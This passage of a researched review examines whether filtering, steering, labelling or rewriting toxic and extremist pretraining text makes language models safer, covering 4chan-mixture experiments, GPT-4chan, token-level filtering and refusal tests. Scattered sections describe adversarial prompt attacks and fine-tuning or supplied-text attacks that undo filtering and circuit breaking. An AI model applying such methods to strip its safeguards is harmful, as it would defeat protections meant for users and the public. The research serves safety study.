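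The team measures the overlap with a quantity it calls entanglement. For feature *i*, with direction *v*ᵢ, it is

Eᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other features *j*

Each *v* has length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that shares its direction with another has an entanglement of 1. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions are entangled too, since moving along one means moving against the other. If toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with another feature, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from that feature. With a cosine of 0.1, they move 1 unit away from it.

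The researchers first tested the idea on a toy model with only four dimensions. Its training data came from three generators, each of which produced sequences of the same four symbols by its own rules. Each combination of generator and symbol counted as a feature, so the model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. A mathematical result called the Welch bound limits how well any model can do this. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

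√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)] = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

The team then made one generator's sequences rarer than the others', by varying amounts, and trained ten models on each dataset. The rare features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8 as their share of the data grew.

This supports the hypothesis for very simple features in a very small model. Toxicity is less simple, because it appears in many topics and styles and people disagree about what counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) still provides some supporting evidence from real language models. It examined factual relations, such as the one between France and Paris, and found that the more often the two terms of a fact appeared together in the pretraining text, the more clearly the model represented the relation as a direction.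 This is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than tone or ideology.

### Six mixtures of C4 and 4chan

For the main experiment, the team used the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. It kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts until they made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the data, so the total rose from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. It trained two models on each mixture. The 4chan text came from a dataset of 134.5 million /pol/ posts from June 2016 to November 2019, described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020).

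The researchers treat C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, but both are exaggerations. C4 includes text from sites such as Stormfront. VICE News (2019) found a hate speech term in one of every 15 posts on 4chan's /pol/ board that year. A post can be hateful without such a term, but much of the board is probably ordinary political argument, jokes and insults. In the paper, "10% toxic data" means 10% 4chan data.

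Detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan text rose. The researchers gave each base model four worked examples, then asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The improvement agrees with the 2023 filtering experiment and extends that result to models not fine-tuned for detection. General knowledge barely changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text. Random guessing would score about 25%.

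The team trained a probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. A probe is a simple classifier that, here, tries to tell toxic from harmless text using only the model's activations. The team used 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had rated for toxicity, holding back a fifth for testing. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any (95% confidence interval: 0.67 to 1.18 points). The model with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters more than the average because developers use those heads for steering.

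A probe can detect toxicity accurately along a direction that also overlaps with politics or religion, so probe accuracy doesn't measure entanglement. The team calculated entanglement only for the toy model, so its claim that 4chan text made toxicity less entangled in Olmo-1B rests on the probes and on how the models responded to steering.

Another of the paper's tests suggests that the toxicity direction may overlap with ordinary mentions of minorities. The researchers trained probes on labelled online comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about six toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the model with 4chan text. The C4 model's list includes "Gay" and "rapper", while the other includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews". If these words lie close to the toxicity direction, steering a model away from it might also make the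 model less likely to mention Jewish or gay people at all. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021, when steering made GPT-2 much worse at predicting tweets that mention minorities. The Harvard team did not test whether their steering had this effect.

### Steering compared with other treatments

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) sorts detoxification methods into those that retrain the model, those that control its choice of words, and those that steer its activations. The Harvard team concentrated on steering, using a method called inference-time intervention. It selects the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic text and, at each step of writing, shifts their activations away from toxicity. In simplified form,

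new activation = old activation + α*v*

where *v* points away from toxicity and α sets the strength. The team tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which it calls weak, medium and strong. Steering leaves the trained model unchanged, so a developer can adjust the strength or switch it off.

The other treatments were a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. The team tested each model on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and measured loss on ordinary web text to see how much the treatment had harmed general performance. In this table, toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and each pair of figures gives the result for the model trained without 4chan text, then for the model trained with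 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: 0% / 10% | Loss: 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
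| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Weak steering lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score by 33 points but the other model's by only 5, and it raised each model's loss by 0.03. The weakly steered 10% model also scored lower on both test sets than two models trained on text with toxicity labels.

Strong steering brought the 10% model's ToxiGen score almost to zero, but it raised the loss to 3.23. Perplexity rose from about 14 to about 25, an increase few developers would accept in a product.

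The increases in loss also fit the hypothesis less well than the toxicity scores do. If 4chan text had made toxicity easier to separate from everything else, the same steering should have raised the 10% model's loss less than the C4 model's. Instead, medium steering raised it by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the C4 model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28, possibly because the same α moves the activations further in a model that represents toxicity more strongly. Steering also reduced the 10% model's toxicity more, but under strong steering both models' loss rose by about 0.013 for each point taken off the ToxiGen score. The clear advantage of 4chan training is limited to weak and medium steering.

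A developer would want to compare the models' toxicity at a similar loss. On ToxiGen, the 10% model was clearly less toxic. It scored 16.3 with weak steering, while the C4 model scored 19.8 with strong steering and had a much higher loss. The results on RealToxicityPrompts were closer. The 10% model with medium steering scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model with strong steering scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

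DPO is in some ways better evidence than steering, because it doesn't depend on finding a toxicity direction. It hardly changed the C4 model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, but it reduced the 10% model's from 46.1 to 13.0, with little increase in loss. Supervised fine-tuning did much less, leaving the 10% model only about two points below the C4 model on each test set, a small gap for an experiment with two training runs per mixture. The fine-tuning data was for general instruction-following and included answers about computer code, so the result is weak evidence about post-training designed to make a model refuse hateful requests.

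In a separate test with 200 adversarial prompts and strong steering, attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a gap of only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Too much 4chan

When 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data, the steered models became more toxic again, although they were still less toxic than the C4 model under the same steering. Toxicity after DPO also fell and then rose. The ToxiGen score was 33.9 with 5% 4chan text, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%.

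The hypothesis doesn't predict this rebound, since more toxic text should keep making the concept more distinct. Perhaps the model's tendency to write toxic text eventually grows faster than the treatment's ability to suppress it. The researchers advise developers to find the best share of 4chan posts by experiment. They chose 10% after seeing the steered models' test scores, which may make the steering results in the table look slightly better than they would on a fresh test.

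### What else could explain the improvement

The steering results may depend on which text the team used to find the toxicity direction. The team trained its attention-head probes on ToxiGen, which is also one of the two test sets, and didn't report what data it used for the steering directions. If it used ToxiGen for those too, steering had an advantage on the ToxiGen prompts. The scores are consistent with this, since with weak steering the 10% model beat the C4 model by 20 points on ToxiGen but by only 5 on RealToxicityPrompts. The DPO results don't have this problem, and the gap between the two models in those results was larger on RealToxicityPrompts.

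The models trained with 4chan posts also trained on more tokens, and extra training of any kind might make a model easier to steer. The 10% mixture contains roughly 2 billion more tokens than C4 alone. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one model at many points in its training. Steering it toward anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through, when the effect rose sharply. Sadness and disgust became steerable later. A model whose training stopped just before such a point could therefore look much harder to steer than one with 10% more training. But extra training can't be the whole explanation, because the mixtures with the most tokens did worse than the 10% mixture. The team that trained the 4chan models could have settled the question by adding 2 billion more tokens of C4 to the baseline. They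 matched the number of tokens for MMLU, but don't report doing so for toxicity.

4chan's style is harder to rule out as an explanation. Posts on /pol/ have their own slang, layout and running jokes. A model trained on them might learn a clear direction for "sounds like 4chan", and steering away from it would reduce toxicity scores without the model better understanding what makes a statement hateful. The probe results are some evidence against this, because ToxiGen's statements are plain sentences and almost all are free of slurs. Researchers could separate the explanations by training on two further mixtures, one with harmless posts from a forum with a similar style and one with hateful text from books or speeches. The second would also be closer to the polite essay on expulsion.

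Perspective may also have mis-scored the output. It tends to miss implicit hate, so a steered model that moved from slurs to politely worded racism would appear to have improved. Incoherent text, a particular risk under strong steering, can also get a low toxicity score. The Harvard team relied on Perspective alone, whereas Welbl and colleagues had people check their detoxified models' output.

The models' size makes the result hard to apply to current systems. Twenty billion tokens is less than 1% of Dolma, which has three trillion. If only 0.6% of a corpus that size were toxic, it would still contain 18 billion toxic tokens, about eight times the amount of 4chan text in the 10% mixture. A large model might then form a distinct concept of toxicity from ordinary web pages. That depends on whether the amount of toxic text matters or its share of the corpus, and the experiment increased both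 together.

The paper says it gives a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. But the experiment added forum posts to C4 and never removed the toxic pages already there. It shows that adding a large amount of 4chan text can help some later treatments work on a small model. It did not test the effect of deleting the worst 1% of a web corpus, which is what a developer may be deciding whether to do.

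### What later studies found

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with larger models or with hateful text from another source. The closest test is in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained some models only on safe text and gave others additional material derived from harmful web pages, either from the start of training or after 20% or 60% of it.

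With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue harmful requests. Probes also separated safe from unsafe text more accurately when the harmful material appeared earlier in training. Both findings fit the Harvard team's argument, at a larger scale and with 30 times as much text. However, instead of using raw posts, Sam and colleagues had another model rewrite the harmful pages to explain the danger, or turn them into conversations in which an assistant refuses. Those explanations and refusals, rather than exposure to the subject, may have made their models safer.

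*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues that methods applied after pretraining can't completely suppress a model's toxicity and that developers should clean the training text instead. It reports that rewriting toxic passages reduced a measure of toxic output from GPT-2 XL from 0.42 to 0.18. But OpenAI had already trained that model on web text that included toxic pages, so the result doesn't show how a model trained only on clean text would behave. The Harvard results don't refute the paper's argument, since even with strong steering the 10% model scored 7.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

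The effect may also be limited to tendencies such as abusiveness, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing medical text made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict. Extremist writing involves both a tendency and specific knowledge, so neither result clearly applies to it.

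### GPT-4chan, a model with no correction

Three years before the Harvard study, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on the same dataset, which contains three and a half years of /pol/ posts. He applied no treatment afterward and set up bots that used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to post on /pol/. According to The Gradient (2022), the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, and many users were confused until the number of posts gave the bots away.

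The model reproduced the board's ideology as well as its insults. In KCramer's discussion thread *Decision to Post*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one user described testing the model four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur. Another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Hugging Face's chief executive wrote in the thread that the company had hosted the model partly to help researchers study such forums. The company later restricted access to the model and then removed it, but The Gradient reports that people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

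GPT-4chan lacked the Harvard models' later correction, but it was also trained on the posts last, with no ordinary text mixed in, whereas the Harvard models were trained on them alongside a much larger amount of C4. Comparing them therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the correction. Both cases do show that 4chan text makes an untreated model more toxic. Far smaller amounts of unsafe text can have a similar effect late in training. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that a small proportion of unsafe examples raised the rate at which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers on one test from 32.0% to 40.7%.

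The Harvard team drew partly on research showing that post-training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text without removing them. If later training can't remove them, the team reasons, a developer may as well give the model a better understanding of toxicity. The added toxicity matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can undo the post-training, as Arnett and colleagues warned. They would then have a model with a ToxiGen score of 49.5 instead of 41.4.

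Kilcher also claimed that 4chan training "leads to a more truthful model" (Fortune, 2022). GPT-4chan did better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but The Gradient points out that all three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. The training may have erased some misconceptions and made GPT-4chan's answers more random. A later model, Yotsuba, supports that reading. Its developers trained the much stronger Qwen 2.5 7B on a cleaned version of the same posts, and their model card on Hugging Face shows its TruthfulQA score falling from 56.3 to 48.5 and its MMLU score from 74.3 to 72.4.

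Detection is a more plausible use. The *GPT-4chan* model card by ykilcher, Kilcher's username, suggests comparing how likely a text is under GPT-4chan and under the original GPT-J:

score = log P(text under GPT-4chan) − log P(text under GPT-J)

A positive score means the text is more typical of /pol/ than of GPT-J's broader training data. The method needs no labelled examples of hate, and nobody has to publish anything the model writes. The card describes early results as promising but gives no figures. The score would probably flag harmless forum slang and could miss extremist prose in an unfamiliar style. It might rise for the hiking invitation if /pol/ users often put 88 in their names, but the moderator would see only a number, with no explanation of what the 88 might mean.

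## Teaching refusal to models that never learned the subject

Longpre and colleagues and the Harvard team both found that models handle toxicity better after training on some of it, but the same does not hold for every subject. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford found that a model that had never learned medicine was easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, a model that had seen no medical words in pretraining refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions.

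This is the strongest evidence that a model can refuse requests about a subject it doesn't know, but the experiment was about medicine. The best evidence that such ignorance lasts comes from an experiment on biology, and neither experiment used toxic or extremist text.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford looked for a way to keep dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons, out of a model. Their models were too small to have such abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge without harming knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and compared three ways of filtering it.

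Document filtering drops every page that a classifier judges medical, while token masking and token removal work on single tokens. Suppose a news story about a council meeting contains the sentence "The mayor missed the vote because surgeons had inserted a stent." A document filter would probably keep the whole story. Token masking lets the model read the whole sentence but doesn't train it to predict the medical words. Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

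About 77% of pages contained at least one medical token. The document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. Document filtering therefore left many medical passages in the corpus and removed a lot of non-medical text. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that reduced medical ability equally, the token filter reduced biology ability less than the document filter did.

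Token removal and document filtering both worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. If the training text grew along with the model, computing power grew roughly with the square of model size, and the matching unfiltered models would have about 22 million parameters for token removal and 330 million for document filtering. The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be an extrapolation.

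The filtered models also scored close to random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine. When asked open questions, they often misused medical words, as in one answer that began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

### The refusal test

For the refusal test, Rathi and Radford further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on health questions that people often type into search engines, each answered with a one-sentence refusal, and on everyday instructions with normal answers. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

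The last column of the results table comes from a separate test of how much medical text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's level. The figures are multiples of the amount that reversed "unlearning", a treatment that scrambles a finished model's knowledge of a subject.

| Filter | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of other questions | Text needed to restore medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
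| None | Baseline | Baseline | None |
| Documents | Slightly above its rate for other questions | Slightly below its rate for health questions | 1.5 |
| Token masking | Slightly below baseline | Close to none | 3 |
| Token removal | Twice the baseline | No notable increase | 13 |

Only the model trained with the medical words removed did better than the unfiltered model. Masking gave no advantage, possibly because the model still read those words and learned something about them from context. The model trained on filtered documents did worst, since it could hardly distinguish the questions it should refuse from those it should answer. That failure may depend on the form of the refusal, because the same model rarely refused ordinary questions when Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

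The doubling is also less impressive than it sounds. If one model refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, the unfiltered model refused at most half the questions it should have. It had too little refusal training, or the wrong kind, and more refusal training might have closed the gap.

Rathi and Radford think the model trained with removal learned an easy rule, which was to refuse any question containing unfamiliar words, since words like "dialysis" were almost new to it. To test this, they trained probes on small models. Probes on the token-filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text about as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would struggle to make it discuss migraines while refusing questions about viruses.

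The same explanation would reconcile this result with the studies of toxicity. A model trained without toxic text has still seen nearly all the words that toxic text contains, but only in harmless contexts. It can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognize toxic text, so it has to judge what a sentence means.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering has to start early. In models with up to 521 million parameters, masking that began 40% of the way through pretraining was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. Sam and colleagues' models were often safest when material about harmful subjects was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through, but that material consisted of rewritten explanations and refusals. Both studies are therefore consistent with keeping raw harmful text out of early training.

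Rathi and Radford point out that a developer could add the missing subject late in training to make a separate version for trusted users. A company could add extremist text in the same way to make a version for its moderators.

*Deep Ignorance*, the study of biological threats, contains the longest test of whether ignorance lasts. The team had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms, or 8.42% of the total. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the remaining text did much worse than a model trained on unfiltered text on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on other subjects.

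The team next tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the removed subject. The models resisted relearning it for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid one of the post-training methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

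*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment and found much weaker protection. Its largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to recover from document filtering. Recovering from token removal took 230,000 tokens, or 2.2 times as many. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine for their largest model.

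The gap between 100,000 tokens and 300 million exists partly because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, which may require little more than learning the papers' vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models knew specific facts. If models relearn style sooner than facts, filtering would protect less well against propaganda, which depends heavily on style.

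Glarou and Jaggi got better protection by using some of the removed documents in training. After every 50 steps of normal pretraining, they took one step on these documents that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after document filtering alone. They did not test whether the resulting model could learn to refuse.

A user can get around a model's ignorance more easily by supplying the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 biology questions, each paired with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes dangerous text, stopped them from using the abstracts. But no defense withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

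A model trained without extremist writing could still use material on the subject that a user pastes into the prompt. This would help a moderator who supplies an encyclopedia entry on hate symbols and asks the model to explain the number 88. But if someone pasted in a manifesto and asked for another like it, only refusal training or a guardrail would prevent the model from writing one.

### Unsafe images from safe parts

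Models can sometimes produce a kind of content that was removed from their training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, covering categories such as nudity, violence and hate. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 designed to elicit unsafe images. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the model's images were unsafe, compared with 16.6% when none of the training images were.

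Missed images can't explain much of the remainder. The researchers trained another model after discarding every image that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, and 13.6% of its output was unsafe. They conclude that the model can combine safe elements into unsafe pictures. A model that can draw a crowd, a flag and a raised arm, for instance, may be able to draw a Nazi rally. (On the 1,000 ordinary prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe whatever the training data.)

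Later training reduced the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers considered safe. The unsafe share of the cleanest model's output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model trained on the most unsafe images also got worse, but the gap between the two narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including what the unsafe prompts described.

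The results by category are the most relevant to extremism. Models trained on more unsafe images produced more nudity and sexual content, but showed no significant trend in hateful images. Seven models are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, a model has to learn what a naked body looks like to depict one, whereas it can make a hateful picture by arranging ordinary things to humiliate someone. Written propaganda may resemble hateful pictures in this respect. A model trained on campaign speeches, advertisements and war reporting already has most of what it needs to write a speech blaming a minority for a country's decline.

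The study tested image generators with no refusal training, so it shows only that filtering left them able to produce unsafe images, not whether they could have learned to refuse.

### Medicine is a topic, extremism is a stance

A classifier can filter out medical texts by topic, but to filter out extremism it has to decide what the writer is promoting. A survivor's memoir, a history of Nazi propaganda and a neo-Nazi pamphlet may share names, places and slogans, and the memoir and the history may quote the pamphlet's sources word for word. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes confusing the two as a known source of error in toxicity classifiers, which can flag someone for quoting an insulting comment they have just deleted.

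Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, show how hard it is even for large models to recognize extremist text. They asked four language models which of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open corpus, met any of three published definitions of extremism. Each model flagged between 390 and 1,262 documents. A fifth model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked each model's list and confirmed between 217 and 280 of the documents on it.

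Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then closely read 30 confirmed documents, ten for each definition. Ten of the 30 contained extremist narratives, and six more were hateful without being extremist. Four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, and one argued against extremism. Another four came from political disputes outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not judge them without more context. The British government's definition did best, but only five of its ten texts were extremist.

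From these results, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 is extremist or hateful. They treat this as a lower bound because they did not check what the models missed. Thirty documents are a small basis for an estimate, but extremist text is clearly much rarer than medical text, so a filter's mistakes matter more.

Suppose a classifier catches every document it should and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 18% of documents are medical, a medical filter removes one non-medical document for every 22 medical ones. If one in 2,000 is extremist or hateful, a filter for those documents removes about 20 harmless documents for every extremist or hateful one. Many of those 20 would probably be news reports, histories and testimony, from which a model could otherwise learn what extremists believe and how they recruit.

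Missed documents also weaken filtering. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their medical labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold, but that meant removing more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that can work with less accurate labels. Developers confine unwanted knowledge to one part of the model during training, then delete that part. The paper cites research in which this approach still worked when the labels identified only half the harmful examples.

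Filtering by token would help with hateful comments on otherwise harmless pages. In the Dolma sample, most of the openly extremist websites supplied one document each, while more of the extremist and hateful text came from comments on message boards and informational sites. A token filter would work less well on the polite essay on expulsion, because no single word in it is extremist in the way that "stent" is medical. The filter would have to remove whole passages, and the model would still learn every word in them from other pages.

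The tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to extremist text either. Its team expects attackers to struggle to find good training data, and notes that the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity materials it drew its documents and questions from cost over $200,000 to make. But extremist text is free, and anyone who wants to teach it to a filtered model can download the /pol/ posts that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan.

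### Open requests and disguised ones

The medical result probably applies to requests that name their subject. If someone asks for a speech praising Hitler, the name and the word "praising" are enough to identify the request. A model can learn both from history books, so it doesn't need training on neo-Nazi speeches to refuse.

The health questions in the refusal test also named their subject openly. A person who wants neo-Nazi recruitment material can ask for a post like the hiking invitation, including the 88. Every word in that request is familiar, so a model that had learned to refuse unfamiliar subjects would write the post. To refuse, the model must have learned the code and recognize its use here.

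If a developer removed everything about Nazism from the training data, including the histories, the subject would be as unfamiliar to the model as medicine was to Rathi and Radford's model. The model might then reliably refuse whenever a user mentions Nazism. But if the neurology result is a guide, it would struggle to distinguish a teacher's question about Nazi propaganda from a request to write some, and it would know too little to answer the teacher anyway.

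Nobody appears to have run the refusal test on extremist text. A useful version would compare three models: one trained on everything, one trained without extremist writing but with histories and news about it, and one trained with neither. Each would get the same refusal training and then be tested on open requests, disguised requests and questions from teachers.

Dolma may offer an easier first step. Of the 30 Dolma documents that Mattheis read, nine were far-right propaganda and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because platforms remove jihadist material more strictly. If a larger sample confirms the imbalance, researchers could test whether models trained on Dolma are worse at spotting disguised jihadist requests than disguised far-right ones.

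## Keeping harmful text but labelling or rewriting it

A filter either keeps a harmful page in the training data or deletes it. Some researchers are looking for a third option, in which the model learns to understand harmful text without learning to generate it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary pretraining teaches both abilities together, because it trains the model to predict every word on a page, but that developers can separate them.

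The sentence "The Marshfolk are ruining our town, and the council should send them all away" is an invented example about an invented people. A developer could treat it in four ways.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Removed | Nothing |
| Tagged | "This is a toxic post. Post: The Marshfolk are ruining our town, and the council should send them all away." |
| Rewritten with context | "Some residents blamed the Marshfolk for the town's problems and wanted to expel them. Blaming a whole people like this is prejudice, and it has often led to violence." |
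| Followed by a refusal | A request for a leaflet against the Marshfolk, then a reply that declines, explains why, and offers to help write about the town's housing shortage |

Only the tagged version keeps the original wording. The experiments with these treatments cover toxicity or harmful requests in general, and none includes separate results for extremist writing.

### A label in front of the text

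After the 2021 experiments linked detoxification to worse performance on minority dialects, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tried labelling toxic text instead of deleting it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), they split their corpus into 2,000-token passages and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4% scored 0.5 or more.

They then tested two kinds of label. MEDA puts a number before the passage, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic passages and "toxicity: 0.1" for some of the least toxic ones. INST uses words, such as "This is a toxic post" or "This is a non-toxic post". Most passages got no label, including a tenth of the toxic ones, so that the model would also learn from ordinary text. When using the finished model, the developer puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

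The team compared both methods with a filter that kept the corpus the same size by replacing toxic passages with harmless ones. The table shows average changes from an untreated model across four combinations of model size and training length. The first results column counts prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

| Method | Prompts with toxic output | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
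| Filter with replacement | −17% | +2.5% |
| MEDA | −54% | +1.4% |
| INST | −61% | +1.3% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the label in the prompt. Without it, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, at about 7%, which is less than the filter achieved. Training on labelled text therefore let the developer control toxicity through the prompt but did little to make the model less toxic by default. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that using the toxic label instead makes the model write toxic text, which is a drawback for an open model that anyone can download.

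The detection results don't favor labelling either, since the filter did slightly better. In one small model, removing 2.5% of documents without replacing them lowered detection by 8%, but it fell only 1.8% when Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of C4. Scores from small models that see 32 examples in a prompt are probably noisy. The Harvard team later used MEDA and INST as the labelled baselines in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

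### Reading toxic words without practicing them

Wang and colleagues applied token masking to toxic words, as Rathi and Radford later did to medical ones. The model isn't trained to produce the toxic words, but it still has to make some use of an insult, for example, to predict the reply.

The researchers took a nearly finished model, OLMo 1B, and repeated the last four billion tokens of its training, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these documents made the model better at detecting toxic comments but also much more toxic. Masking improved detection more than ordinary training did, and the model's output was far less toxic. Training on only the harmless sentences from Reddit did not improve detection, so the toxic words seem to matter. But those sentences don't explain abuse, so this result doesn't show that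 an encyclopedia article about it would fail too.

A harsher version penalized the model for predicting toxic words. The model then predicted harmless Reddit text slightly worse than it did with masking (a perplexity of 17.9 against 17.1), perhaps because the penalty pushed it away from Reddit's style as a whole. The penalty could also push the model away from a dialect that the classifier often mistakes for abuse.

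In a second experiment, the team trained a model on facts about fictional authors while masking the authors' names. It answered 20.8% of questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% with no training on the facts. It wrote an author's name in 4.1% of its answers, versus 34.3% after ordinary training. A model trained this way can therefore answer questions about things it rarely names. It might be able to explain a code that a moderator pastes in, but not list the codes a moderator should look for.

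### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined rewriting, refusals and tags in a model with 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. They began by having GPT-4o mini score web pages for safety:

- 0: nothing unsafe
- 1: mild swearing or mild adult themes
- 2: minor insults, or casual medical or financial advice
- 3: stereotypes and prejudice without aggression, or moderate violence
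- 4: slurs, conspiracy theories or extremist beliefs
- 5: hate speech, threats or calls for violence

A text gets the highest score that applies. Unusually, this scale includes extremist beliefs, but it also covers much that is unrelated to hatred. The polite essay on expulsion could score 3 for prejudice or 4 for extremism.

GPT-4o mini was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used two smaller classifiers and kept the higher of their scores. Together they caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o mini had scored 1 or more, but only 75% of those it had scored 3 or more, compared with 9% for the profanity checker used on the Pile. Some other models the team tried were far too sensitive. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

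For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions in styles such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between parent and child. The team prompted it to keep the ideas, explain why they were sensitive, and make every sentence safe on its own. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses. It also turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson, which it calls moral education.

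Finally, the team tagged unsafe passages by inserting a special marker, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions, so that the model would learn to predict the marker near such text. SafeBeam uses those predictions when the model writes. At each step it considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability.

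### Safe text alone did worst

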